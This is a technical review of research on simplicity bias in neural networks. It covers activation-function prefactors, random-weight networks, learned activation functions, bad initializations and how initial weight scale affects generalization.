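The researchers trained four-layer networks with 128 neurons per layer, using five random starts for each setting. The ReLU networks could reach perfect training accuracy on the two harder versions, so they could represent the training labels. Their errors came from how they filled the gaps between training points. In the photograph experiment, Teney and colleagues found that a trained network departs from its preferred complexity (the level its architecture produces with random weights) just enough to fit the training points. A ReLU network's output changes smoothly between those points, but the correct label in this task keeps switching.

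Some networks with other activations learned all three versions if the prefactor suited the task. Teney and colleagues looked most closely at Gaussian activations, with prefactors up to 8. For each version, they fitted a parabola to the test accuracies. The peak moved to larger prefactors as the label switched more often. Here, an intervention that raises complexity improved accuracy on unshifted test data.

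This result is compatible with the Boolean experiments, in which the chaotic tanh network had no clear advantage even on complex targets. Most of those targets were shuffled strings, and the most complex ones had no pattern that a learner could use. The remainder tasks, by contrast, have a short, exact rule. Their labels are irregular only in that they change often, and a network with a suitable bias can learn this kind of irregularity from examples.

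Teney and colleagues also stated their idea formally. Each architecture has a preferred complexity *c*, which training changes to *g*(*c*), where *g* is an unknown increasing function. Of two architectures, the one whose *g*(*c*) is closer to the target's complexity should predict better. Their own results show that this claim is too strong, because some activations failed on the remainder tasks at every prefactor, including values that should have given a good match. They therefore call matching complexity helpful but not sufficient. Activations with the same average frequency can produce visibly different patterns, which a single number doesn't capture. Teney and colleagues later looked for better matches by learning a separate activation function for each dataset.

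### Coloured digits

The second experiment with the prefactor tested reliance on a spurious feature. Each image showed a handwritten digit next to a band of uniform grey (the image's "colour"). The network had to output a number between 0 and 1 that was proportional to the digit. In 97% of the training images, the band's brightness was proportional to the same number, and in the other 3% it was random. The band was therefore a less reliable cue than the digit, but much easier to use.

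After training, the researchers measured accuracy on two test sets. In one, the digit still determined the correct answer and the band was random. In the other, the band determined the answer and the digit was random. They trained networks with two layers of 64 neurons and varied the prefactor from 0 to 4, with the following results:

- With a small prefactor, the untrained networks were simple, and the trained ones mostly relied on the band.
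- At a middle setting, accuracy on the digit reached its peak.
- With a larger prefactor, accuracy on the digit fell again. It fell most with sine activations, whose complexity also rose fastest.

A preference for the band cannot explain why accuracy fell after the peak. If simplicity bias only drew networks to easy cues, weakening it further should have done no harm. Teney and colleagues conclude that recognizing digits has an intermediate complexity, which suits networks near the middle of the range. The complexity of the untrained networks rose steadily over the same range, so predictions improved with complexity up to the peak and worsened beyond it.

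The researchers define accuracy as 1 minus the average absolute error and treat 0.5 as chance level. But if all digits are equally common, a network that always answers 0.5 is off by less than 0.3 on average and scores above 0.7. A network that relies entirely on the band would score about 0.65 on the digit test, because its answers would be unrelated to the digit. The useful part of the scale is therefore narrower than a chance level of 0.5 implies. This makes the size of the gains and losses hard to compare with ordinary classification accuracy, but it does not affect the position of the peak.

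### Random weights that happen to fit the data

An untrained network that computes simple functions might predict well if it happens to fit the training examples. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, had already tested this with a guess-and-check procedure that redraws all the weights until the network fits the training set. This is the slow kind of training that Bayes' rule describes. It never adjusts existing weights, so the usual explanations based on gradient descent do not apply to it.

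Guess-and-check is only practical for tiny training sets. Random guessing between two classes gets all 16 labels right about once in 65,000 attempts, and all 32 right about once in 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and tested the resulting networks on 10,000 other images. Their version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, had more than 10,000 weights and was flexible enough to fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. But the networks found by guess-and-check had test accuracy similar to that of networks trained by gradient descent, and well above that of linear models.

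Chiang and colleagues explained this with the volume hypothesis, which holds that weight settings that fit the training data and predict well on new data take up far more space than those that fit but predict badly. A random draw from the settings that fit will therefore usually predict well. On this view, gradient descent is only a fast way to find solutions that the architecture already makes likely.

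When Teney and colleagues repeated the test with squared error instead of cross-entropy loss, the conclusion did not change. When they replaced the standard network with the Fourier network, the good predictions disappeared. This is expected from the flat spectrum, because in white noise a correct value at one point carries no information about any other. They concluded that the volume hypothesis depends on how an architecture translates weights into functions. Random weights predict well in a standard network because nearly all of them give simple functions, and a simple function that fits the examples is often close to the target.

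### How much gradient descent adds

The claim that guess-and-check matches gradient descent did not hold up so well. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem in the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from weights drawn between −1 and 1, which are large for this network. Its outputs are then also large, so the loss is already very low once all the training images are on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. The training steps become tiny, and the boundary stays close to the training images. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks per method and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

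| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, initial weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard initial weights | 96.3% |

Smaller weights do not help guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network does not change the labels it assigns. Chiang and colleagues also rescaled the networks' weights and then compared only networks with similar loss. In their slides, they concede that gradient descent "would perform much much better" without this restriction.

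Both the architecture and the training algorithm contribute to accuracy. Random networks that fit just 16 images were far more accurate than chance, and proper training removed most of the remaining errors. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from networks found by guess-and-check, accuracy improved in almost every case.

Making the networks wider left the accuracy of guess-and-check roughly unchanged, which agrees with the finding that width does not affect the complexity of random networks. The accuracy of gradient descent did improve with width, so this benefit came from training. Making the networks deeper lowered the accuracy of guess-and-check, while that of gradient descent either fell or stayed the same.

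Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to deeper networks having more complex functions, partly because deeper networks with random weights fitted the training images less often. This is hard to reconcile with the ReLU perceptrons of Teney and colleagues, whose complexity did not rise with depth. Deeper networks could also fit less often because their functions are very simple. A network that gives nearly every image the same label cannot separate two classes, and Peleg and Hein note that random networks can tend to do this. However, the boundaries in deeper networks lay closer to the images, which supports Peleg and Hein's explanation. Neither study measured complexity and accuracy together as depth changed.

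Peleg and Hein could not test larger training sets by guessing. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. It allowed each weight only two values, −1 and 1, to keep the problem manageable. The algorithm repeatedly flips a few weights and tends to reject moves towards combinations it has already visited often. Combinations that are more common among random weights need larger corrections to make the algorithm visit all combinations equally often, so the corrections show how common each combination is.

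The study covered three convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing images). Gradient descent had its largest advantage over random weights with 30 training images, and the gap generally shrank with 300 and 600. This may explain why an earlier study with more data, which used simulation methods from molecular dynamics, often found random weights as good as gradient descent or better. The architecture's bias alone seems to narrow the choice to good functions only when there is enough data. It is not known whether the trend continues for ordinary weights and training sets of many thousands of images.

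### A proof for random ReLU networks

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proved that guess-and-check can predict well in ReLU networks of any depth if a small network, of width *w* and depth *d*, closely reproduces the target function. A larger network, of width *W* and depth *D*, can then imitate the small one in a huge number of ways, because only the weights that feed the *w* useful neurons in each layer need particular values. There are roughly w × W such weights per layer, or w × W × D in total, and the rest can vary freely.

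If *q* describes how precisely each of these weights has to be set, a random draw imitates the small network with a probability of roughly q^(−wWD). Since an imitation fits the training data, this is also a lower limit on P(S), the probability that random weights fit the training set. The earlier limit on the error, ln(1/P(S))/m, then becomes approximately

ε ≤ w × W × D × ln(q) / m

for *m* training examples. In general, ln(q) grows in proportion to the depth *d* of the small network. Suppose that the large network has 10 layers of 100 neurons and the small one has 3 layers of 5. The large network has over 90,000 weights, but w × d × W × D is only 15,000. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit on the error becomes useful once there are well over 15,000 examples. The same reasoning covers data with some wrong labels, since a slightly larger network can reproduce the target and also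 fit the wrong labels as narrow spikes.

The proof supports the idea that architecture alone can favour good solutions, but "simple" here means that a small ReLU network can compute the function. Such a function need not be smooth, and the output of a small but deep network can switch many times. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the error, which is too loose to predict the accuracies measured in random-weight experiments with the few hundred examples they have used so far.

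## Learned activation functions: where more complexity helps

Some activation functions failed on the remainder tasks with every prefactor. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues used an algorithm to learn the shape of the function itself, separately for each dataset. The learned functions were hardly better than ReLU on image classification but clearly better on regression, many tabular datasets and arithmetic. Where the researchers measured complexity, the gains often came with more complex functions.

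### How the search works

An activation function turns one number into another, so it can be drawn as a curve. Teney and colleagues used a linear spline, a curve made by connecting neighbouring control points with straight lines. They spaced about 50 points evenly between inputs of −5 and 5 and defined the curve by the points' heights. A linear spline can approximate ReLU, a wave or a sudden jump equally easily. Many earlier methods represented the activation function with a small ReLU network, which has a simplicity bias of its own.

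The search adjusts the heights as follows:

1. Set all the heights to zero, or to the shape of ReLU.
2. Give the network new random weights, and split the training data into a part for training and a part for validation.
3. In the inner loop, train the weights on the first part while the curve stays fixed.
4. In the outer loop, measure the loss on the validation part and move the heights slightly in the direction that reduces it.
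5. Go back to step 2 and train a little longer this time. Stop when the validation results get worse.

Using new weights in every round keeps the curve from adapting to one network. Step 4 calculates how changing the curve would have affected the training in step 3. Tracing this effect through the whole inner loop takes too much memory, so the researchers usually traced only the last five steps of the loop. The search often got stuck in poor solutions, so they ran it several times with different settings and kept the curve with the best validation accuracy. They then froze this curve, trained new networks with it in the usual way, and compared them with ReLU networks.

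Picking the best of several runs could make the learned curves look better than they are. Teney and colleagues checked this on one regression task, where ReLU networks reached 53.1% accuracy. The best run with a learned curve reached 57.2%, and the average over all such runs was 56.6%, so selection explains little of the gain.

### The same images as classes and as numbers

The image experiments trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). In ordinary classification, ReLU and the learned curves had similar accuracy, roughly 95% to 97% on MNIST and 48% to 51% on CIFAR-10. Searches that started from ReLU ended at a smooth curve very similar to GELU, while those that started from zero ended at wavelets (short bursts of waves), which were about as accurate as ReLU. ReLU is therefore close to a good solution for these tasks, but not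 the only one. Since fully connected networks misclassify about half of the CIFAR-10 images, the result applies to the best activation function for this architecture, not the best bias for images in general.

In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had language models propose activation functions as computer code. They scored each proposal by the errors that small networks using it made on artificial data outside the training range. This search also frequently rediscovered GELU.

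Teney and colleagues then used the same images for a regression task. The network had a single output and had to predict the class number, from 0 to 9, rescaled to between −1 and 1. A prediction counted as correct if the nearest class number was the right one. The regression target is more irregular because similar images can need very different outputs. In Fashion-MNIST, for example, T-shirts are class 0 and shirts are class 6. The table gives the accuracy of networks with four hidden layers.

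| Dataset | ReLU | Curve learned on the same dataset | Curve learned on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% | 76.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9% | 75.1% | 72.8% |
| SVHN | 42.9% | 54.1% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% | 17.4% |

The gains depended heavily on the dataset. The curve learned on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on MNIST to 57.6%, and three of the four curves did worse than ReLU on average across the datasets. So no single activation function is better for regression, at least among these.

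The researchers plotted each trained network's test accuracy against its total variation, their measure of complexity. They measured total variation along 200 paths of 100 points each, after subtracting the straight line between each path's two end values so that a linear model scores zero. Accuracy showed no clear relation to complexity in classification, but in regression the two rose together, and the networks with curves learned from zero were the most accurate.

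On SVHN, however, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions differed in accuracy at the same complexity. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the search must have improved something that total variation does not measure.

### Tables and decision trees

Neural networks have long had trouble with tabular data, in which each column holds a different kind of information. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared them with decision trees on 45 datasets. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of thresholds on single columns, such as whether a price is above 100, and the strongest tree-based methods combine many trees. The trees performed better even after the researchers had tried about 400 settings of each method on each dataset.

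To find out why, Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the training labels, moving each case's label towards those of similar cases. Light smoothing clearly lowered the trees' accuracy on the test data but barely affected the networks. The irregular details of the labels therefore contained real information, which the trees learned and the networks mostly missed. They also found that uninformative columns harmed networks more than trees. A fully connected network learns as well from weighted sums of the columns as from the original columns, so it gains nothing from each column having its own meaning.

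Teney and colleagues used 16 of these datasets, all with two classes. Their ReLU networks were usually less accurate than trees. Tanh networks with a prefactor tuned to each dataset closed the gap, as did networks with a learned activation function. The best networks applied a separate learned function to each column of the data before the first layer, and they sometimes beat the trees.

The separate curves produce sharp boundaries at particular values of single columns, much as a tree does. They therefore address both mixed columns and smoothness, so it is unclear which mattered more to their success. Tanh with a prefactor is better evidence that complexity helps, because it treats all columns alike and has only one constant to tune.

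The relationship between accuracy and complexity varied across tabular datasets. On a credit card default dataset, the most accurate networks had low complexity, and ReLU did nearly as well as the learned activation functions. On another credit dataset, accuracy was highest at a higher complexity, and the learned functions improved more on ReLU. Teney and colleagues attribute the larger gains on such datasets to overcoming simplicity bias.

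Networks have since caught up with trees by other means. *TabArena* (2025) reports that newer networks matched or beat boosted trees in a comparison on 51 tasks. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared trees, ordinary networks and a pretrained network called TabPFN on up to 3,030 datasets, and no type of model dominated. The original *TabPFN* paper (2022) describes a model that is biased toward simple causal explanations and learns rather smooth functions. A network can therefore be competitive on tables without a general bias toward irregular functions.

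### Did complexity produce the gains?

The search optimized performance on validation data, and the researchers measured complexity only afterwards. The plots therefore show that accurate networks were often complex, but several factors other than complexity could have produced this pattern.

Training time is one possible explanation for the link between complexity and accuracy. The networks in the fuller set of plots differ in their number of training steps as well as their activation functions. Complexity increased steadily during training in the networks that Teney and colleagues followed, and test accuracy usually improves during training too, at least at first. A single network measured at several moments could therefore produce a rising line even if its complexity had no effect on its accuracy.

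The learned curves may have helped mainly by making the training data easier to fit, in which case the results are weak evidence about inductive bias. On the regression version of CIFAR-10, the networks got at most about 40% of the training images right. On the task where ReLU reached 53.1% and the standard search 57.2%, the researchers also ran the search with training loss as its objective. The resulting curve reached 56.7%, so about 3.6 points of the 4.1-point gain over ReLU did not depend on choosing a curve for its performance on held-out data.

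The measure itself adds some uncertainty. Doubling all of a classifier's outputs doubles their total variation without changing any predicted class, so a higher value can mean only that the outputs are larger. Values also can't be compared between datasets, because the distances between data points differ.

One observation does tie the complexity to the activation function. On a dataset of electricity prices, Teney and colleagues shifted the weights of trained networks in random directions and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. Complexity was much higher around the most accurate network, which had a learned curve for each column, than around the others. The learned curves had made complex functions more common throughout that region of weights, which training time alone would not explain.

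The correlation is enough to reject the general rule that more complex functions predict worse, because under that rule the simpler regression networks would have been the most accurate. But attributing the gains to complexity would require raising it while keeping the fit to the training data, the training time and the treatment of columns the same, and the search changed several of these at once.

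### Steering a network between two cues

Teney and colleagues reported accuracy but no complexity values for the shortcut and arithmetic tasks. The shortcut task was a harder version of the MNIST-CIFAR experiment, with all ten classes of each dataset. They ran the search twice, once with validation images in which only the digit was predictive and once with images in which only the photograph was.

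As in the original experiment, ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, and their accuracy on the photograph was no better than the 10% expected by chance. Using the activation function learned for photographs raised this accuracy, but it stayed lower than in a network trained on images where only the photograph predicted the label. The gain also depended on stopping early, because with enough further training the network went back to relying mainly on the digit.

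Finding this curve required labelled examples in which the digit no longer predicted the label. Someone who does not know which cue will fail has no such examples, and Teney and colleagues do not present the method as a remedy for shifted data.

### Arithmetic and delayed generalization

Networks that learn arithmetic often fit the training examples early, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then improve sharply, a pattern called grokking. Teney and colleagues suspected that a mismatch between the target function and the network's bias caused this. They tested 22 tasks, each combining two inputs by a fixed rule, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27. That task has 27 × 27 = 729 possible examples, and the networks trained on 80% of them.

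With a learned activation function, networks reached high test accuracy on this task about ten times faster than with ReLU, and the long delay almost disappeared. Learned functions also raised the final accuracy on some harder tasks that ReLU networks never solved. A few networks with learned functions lost test accuracy as training went on, which did not happen to ReLU networks once they had generalized. The researchers could not explain this difference.

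The curves also helped on tasks other than the ones they were learned on. Teney and colleagues scored each curve on each task as a percentage of the best result for that task, using speed for the easy tasks and accuracy for the hard ones. ReLU averaged 19.9%, curves learned on a single task averaged 54.0%, and one curve learned on all the tasks together reached 61.5%.

The curves learned for remainder addition looked like sine waves, with a frequency that depended on the divisor. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved how well sine functions suit this problem. Suppose a network has to give the remainder of a sum *s* after division by *p*. It can turn the sum into an angle of 2πs/p, so that adding *p* makes one full turn and changes nothing. Two sine neurons, one of them shifted by a quarter turn, give the sine and cosine of this angle.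 From these two numbers the last layer can compute a score for each possible answer *k*:

score(k) = cos(2π(s − k) / p)

The score is highest when *k* is the correct remainder. Two neurons are therefore enough for sums of any length. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no added constants needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons for a sum of *m* numbers, which is 83 for a thousand numbers and a divisor of 10. (For two numbers, as in Teney and colleagues' tasks, the limit is below zero and rules nothing out.)

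The sine network predicts well because its period matches the task. A function that oscillated just as much with the wrong period would give wrong answers. Huang and Li also cite a result that a single sine function with an adjustable frequency can fit any labels on a set of suitably chosen whole numbers, however large the set. This flexibility alone does not guarantee good predictions.

Vitvitskyi and colleagues found that a small periodic addition to GELU can also help. One of their functions multiplies GELU by 1 + 0.5 sinc(x), where sinc is a wave that fades as x moves away from zero. It maintained accuracy on image tasks and improved results on CLRS-30, a benchmark that tests whether networks trained on small instances of classic algorithms can handle larger ones. A more elaborate function did better on their artificial data but did not generalize well to any of the new datasets.

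All of Teney and colleagues' 2025 results come from fully connected networks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues followed up in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) by learning new activation functions for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers with these functions learned four-digit addition and a nested arithmetic task two to three times faster than standard transformers, but most of the benefit did not carry over to other algorithmic tasks.

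Learned activation functions brought small gains on ordinary text. A two-layer model that predicted the next token in children's stories was right 63.7% of the time with GELU and 64.4% with a learned activation function. Its accuracy fell to 47.7% with a plain sinc activation, below the 59.9% of a version with no activation function in its fully connected layers.

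## Starting training from weights that favour memorization

Learning a new activation function changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell whether complexity itself affected accuracy. A more controlled test keeps the architecture and training data the same and changes only the starting weights. Researchers have done this by first training a network on random labels, or by drawing larger random weights.

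Both methods can produce networks that fit every training example but do much worse on new ones, sometimes no better than chance. However, common training settings such as weight decay can restore most of the lost accuracy, and larger initial weights do not always make the learned function more complex.

### Fitting random labels first

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, asked whether stochastic gradient descent finds simple solutions even from a bad starting point. They built the bad start from the training images alone, without the correct labels:

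1. Make several copies of each training image and blank out a random set of pixels in each copy.
2. Give every copy a random label.
3. Train a network from ordinary random weights until it gets all these labels right, or stops improving.

Copies of the same image usually have different labels, so the network has to learn a very irregular function. Training then continued on the original images with the correct labels.

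They compared plain gradient descent with versions using up to three standard additions. Data augmentation randomly crops and flips the images. Weight decay penalizes large weights. Momentum makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier steps. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Additions to plain training | Random start | Start from random labels |
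|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Weight decay and data augmentation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain training, the bad start lowered accuracy by almost 29 points. Any single addition to plain training recovered most of the lost accuracy, and with two or more the starting point hardly mattered. The researchers found the same pattern with four architectures on four image datasets. The largest drops, of up to 40%, were on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Making more randomly labelled copies of each image made the drop larger.

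The networks that did badly also looked more complex. They had larger weights, and tiny changes to an image, chosen to alter its predicted label, succeeded more often. This suggests that the boundaries between classes ran close to the images. Liu and colleagues drew the boundary for a small example with two clouds of points. It was contorted after training on random labels and stayed contorted after plain training on the correct ones. When training on the correct labels included data augmentation and weight decay, the boundary became a simple line midway between the clouds.

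Plain training from the bad start also moved the weights very little. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the starting and final weights, divided by the size of the final weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this was about 0.95 from a random start but only 0.2 from the bad one. Gradient descent apparently changed the weights just enough to fit the new labels.

With all three additions, the distance from the bad start was 12.4 times the size of the final weights. The starting weights must therefore have been at least 11 times as large as the final ones, so much of the movement must have been shrinkage.

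Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization, meaning penalties and other measures against overfitting, matters more for good predictions than researchers had thought. However, momentum removed nearly the whole gap by itself, even though it does not penalize complex functions. At the setting in this experiment, momentum makes repeated steps in one direction about ten times as long, and the researchers note that very large steps could free a network from a bad start. The recovery may therefore come as much from moving far enough from the starting weights as from any added preference for simplicity.

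*How You Start Matters for Generalization* (Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on nine image architectures, without data augmentation. Pretraining on shuffled labels lowered CIFAR-10 test accuracy for all nine, although each still reached 100% on the training images. The drop ranged from about 6 points for DenseNet to 37 for ConvMixer. DenseNet was also among the least affected in the earlier study.

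### Does a complex start stay complex?

Ramasinghe and colleagues attribute these losses to high frequencies in the starting function. To illustrate this, they sampled a slow sine wave at regular intervals and trained a ReLU network on the points. Starting from ordinary random weights, the network learned the slow wave. A network first trained on a wave ten times as fast also fitted the points, but it kept the fast wave between them. The researchers argue that this happens because gradient descent changes low frequencies first and stops once the training error is zero.

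The choice of waves made this outcome easy to produce. The fast wave completes exactly five cycles between neighbouring training points, so it has the same height at all of them. The network could fit the data by adding the slow wave and a constant to the fast wave, and removing the fast wave would not reduce the training error any further.

Teney and colleagues dispute the conclusion that starting from a complex function causes the trained function to be complex. In their view, starting complexity predicts final complexity because the architecture biases both functions towards a particular level of complexity.

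To test this, they trained ReLU and tanh networks on fast two-dimensional waves and then on slower waves that ran in a different direction. Early in the second phase, the tanh networks retained much more of the fast pattern than the ReLU networks. Shuffling the weights within each layer between the two phases left the ReLU networks with none of the fast pattern, but the tanh networks still retained some. This fits their finding that a tanh network stores part of its complexity in the sizes of its weights.

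With enough further training, the effect of the first phase disappeared. Teney and colleagues call these results preliminary but say that they disprove the causal claim. They suspect that Ramasinghe and colleagues stopped training too early.

Liu and colleagues trained the same architecture from two starting points, so a preference built into the architecture cannot explain the difference in accuracy. Stopping early is not a good explanation either, because they trained for 350 passes through the CIFAR data, by which point test accuracy had levelled off.

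A better explanation is that the experiments differed in how much the second phase of training had to change the network. A fast wave differs from a slow one almost everywhere, so a network that trains on enough points of the slow wave has to unlearn the fast one. In the experiment by Ramasinghe and colleagues, the fast wave was compatible with the new training points. The image networks were in between, because most of their random labels were wrong but small changes to the weights were enough to correct them. A complex starting point can therefore cause a complex result, but only if later training doesn't remove the complexity.

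### Larger random weights and extreme memorization

Pretraining on random labels is an artificial way to get a bad start. In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) instead used ordinary random weights and changed only their size. Their main network had one hidden layer, usually of 1,024 neurons. They drew the weights into this layer from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and left the output layer's initialization unchanged. They trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, in the main experiments until the network classified every training image correctly.

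With sine activations, test accuracy fell as σ increased, eventually approaching chance level even though training accuracy was perfect. The researchers call this combination extreme memorization. They found it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and in both two-layer and four-layer networks.

The cause is that large weights make the hidden signals of different images unrelated. Suppose that two images are a distance *d* apart. Multiply the two outputs of each hidden neuron and add up the products over all *h* neurons. Mehta and colleagues proved that the average of this sum over random weights, ignoring its sign, is at most

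h × exp(−σ²d²/2)

For images a distance of 1 apart, the limit per neuron is 0.61 when σ is 1 and about 0.000004 when σ is 5. A training step on one image changes the output weights in proportion to that image's hidden signals. If another image's signals are unrelated to these, the step barely changes the network's output for that other image. The network can then learn each training image's label separately, and what it learns about one picture of a ship does not help it recognize another.

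Training could in principle correct the hidden layer, but large weights barely move relative to their size. To check whether a poor choice of step size was responsible, the researchers tried a wide range of step sizes for the first layer. They still found extreme memorization when σ was large, and beyond a certain step size, the network stopped fitting even the training images.

ReLU networks also became less accurate with larger weights, but the drop was much smaller. Larger weights only scale up a ReLU network's outputs, so Mehta and colleagues attributed the drop to the loss function.

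Suppose a network is trained with cross-entropy on ten classes. If its initial outputs are close to zero, it gives every class a probability of about 10%. All images of a class then produce the same error signal, which is to raise the correct class by 0.9 and lower each of the others by 0.1. If the initial outputs are very large, the network is almost certain of a random answer. Images it happens to classify correctly produce no error signal, and the signal from each of the others depends on which wrong answer the network gave. Training steps for images of the same class therefore have less in common.

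Similar arguments apply to two other losses. The hinge loss requires the correct class to lead by a fixed margin, which becomes negligible when the outputs are large. With squared error, the labels have little effect on the loss when the random outputs are large. The researchers point out that rescaling the loss to match the outputs should remove the problem in each case.

Mehta and colleagues also measured how well the training steps for images of the same class agreed. Both this agreement and test accuracy fell as σ increased, and the hidden signals of images in a class were more alike in better architectures. These are correlations, and Mehta and colleagues note that the link no longer holds for very small weights, where further reductions do not improve accuracy.

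In the Boolean experiments, by contrast, larger weights barely reduced the accuracy of ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy. The image experiments differed in many ways, including that they scaled up the weights much more (usually in tenfold steps) and in only one layer. A loss of accuracy after scaling up the weights does not by itself show that simplicity bias mattered.

### Unseen combinations in transformers

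In transformers, the size of the initial weights can also affect which of two rules the network learns. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this with a small arithmetic task in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*. Each input contained a number, two symbols that stood for operations, and some irrelevant numbers. The four possible operations were +5, +1, −2 and −8, and the correct output came from applying the two operations to the number in order. For example, 50 followed by the symbols for +5 and +1 gives 56.

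Four operations make 16 ordered pairs. The researchers trained networks on 14 of them with correct answers and on one more, −2 followed by −8, which they deliberately mislabelled as −6 instead of −10. They held out the reverse pair, −8 followed by −2, for testing. On that pair, a network that had learned the separate operations would subtract 10, while one that had learned to treat a pair and its reverse alike would subtract 6.

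They drew the initial weights of each layer from a bell curve with standard deviation

1 / (n_in)^γ

where n_in is the number of inputs to the layer. A higher γ means smaller weights: with 100 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.1 for γ = 0.5 and 0.01 for γ = 1. Transformers with small initial weights tended to subtract 10, and those with larger ones subtracted 6, in nearly 100% of cases at some settings. With still larger weights, deep models did poorly even on pairs from the training set. GPT-2 showed a similar trend.

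Zhang and colleagues explain this by how much each solution must store. Learning the separate operations takes four rules, treating reversed pairs alike takes ten (one for each pair regardless of order), and memorizing takes a separate entry for every training example. A network that starts with small weights must enlarge them to fit anything, so training tends to find the solution that needs the least growth. Consistent with this, the networks that subtracted 10 had weights that lined up in a few directions and internal codes for numbers that were arranged by size. The other networks lacked this clear structure.

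It is debatable whether subtracting 6 is an error. The operations are all additions or subtractions, so their order never matters, and every reversed pair in the training data had the same total as the original. A network that applies this pattern to the mislabelled pair has also generalized from the data. The experiment is better evidence that the initial scale of the weights determines which of two rules the network learns than that small weights give more accurate answers. The reported accuracies are the best from nine step sizes, averaged over three random seeds, so they may not describe a typical run.

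Later work calls setting the initial scale and weight decay together "complexity control". *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports that small initial weights and stronger weight decay both help transformers handle unseen combinations. It adds that these settings may weaken the models' ability to memorize, and suggests combining parts with different initial scales in one model.

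*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) used a version of the task in which the order of the operations matters. There were 16 possible inputs and eight operations, each a random rearrangement of the inputs. A two-layer transformer was trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations and tested on the other 19. Treating reversed pairs alike would usually give wrong answers here, so accuracy on the unseen pairs is easy to interpret.

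In this study a higher γ means *larger* weights, because the standard deviation is γ/√n_in. The smallest weights were not the best:

| Setting | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| No weight decay, any initial scale | 13% to 17% |
| Moderate weight decay, γ = 0.8 | 90% (the best average) |
| γ = 1.1, 12 random seeds | At least 84% in all 12 |
| γ = 0.5, 12 random seeds | Above 50% in only 8 |

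Without weight decay, the network did not find the general rule at any initial scale. Too much weight decay also prevented it from finding the rule, except at small initial scales. These results contradict the advice that smaller initial weights are always better, but only for a limited range, since the weights at γ = 1.1 are just over twice as large as those at γ = 0.5.

The timing of weight decay mattered too. In runs of 20,000 steps, Ali applied it for only 5,000 steps, at four times the usual strength so that the total stayed the same. Applying it in the middle of training gave 74% to 93% accuracy, compared with 91% when it was applied throughout. Applying it only during the first or last 5,000 steps gave about 15%. Starting the early window 100 steps into training, instead of at the beginning, raised average accuracy from 15% to 61%, and starting it 400 steps in raised it to 93%.

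The same initial weights could therefore lead to memorization or to the general rule, depending on when the penalty was active. This agrees with the image experiments, in which how the network was trained afterwards determined how much its initial weights mattered. However, the timing effect may be specific to this kind of task. Ali did not find it in modular arithmetic, where constant weight decay worked five times faster. On SCAN, which tests understanding of new command combinations, the transformers failed with every schedule.

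### Larger weights and a misleading cue

In all these experiments, a network loses accuracy by keeping the wrong kind of complexity. Preserving some complexity from the start might help when a simple cue is misleading. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that in two-layer networks with very small initial weights, the influential neurons soon line up in a few directions that depend on the data, and that adding neurons does not add directions. For one type of artificial data, it also shows that the other features become negligible late in training, under an assumption supported by simulations.

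To look for this effect in a deeper network, they trained ResNet18 on the ten-class version of the MNIST-CIFAR images, with random digits in the shifted data. At several points in training, they fitted a new linear classifier to the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, using labelled shifted images. The classifier's accuracy on other shifted images measured how much usable information about the photographs remained.

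With initial weights at 1/32 of their standard size, this accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for a network that had trained on photographs alone. It then fell by 8.13 ± 0.80 points between passes 64 and 256 through the data. At the standard size, the fall was 6.43 ± 2.43 points. Tsoy and Konstantinov take this as evidence that larger initial weights help a network retain complex features. But the two falls differ by only 1.7 points, less than the uncertainty in the second figure, so the difference may be due to chance.

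The information about the photographs had become weaker but was still there. Without a penalty on large weights, the new linear classifier's accuracy no longer fell, but its weights had to be about 50 times as large. The late drop in accuracy also disappeared when 5% of the training digits did not match their photographs, presumably because the digit alone could no longer predict every label.

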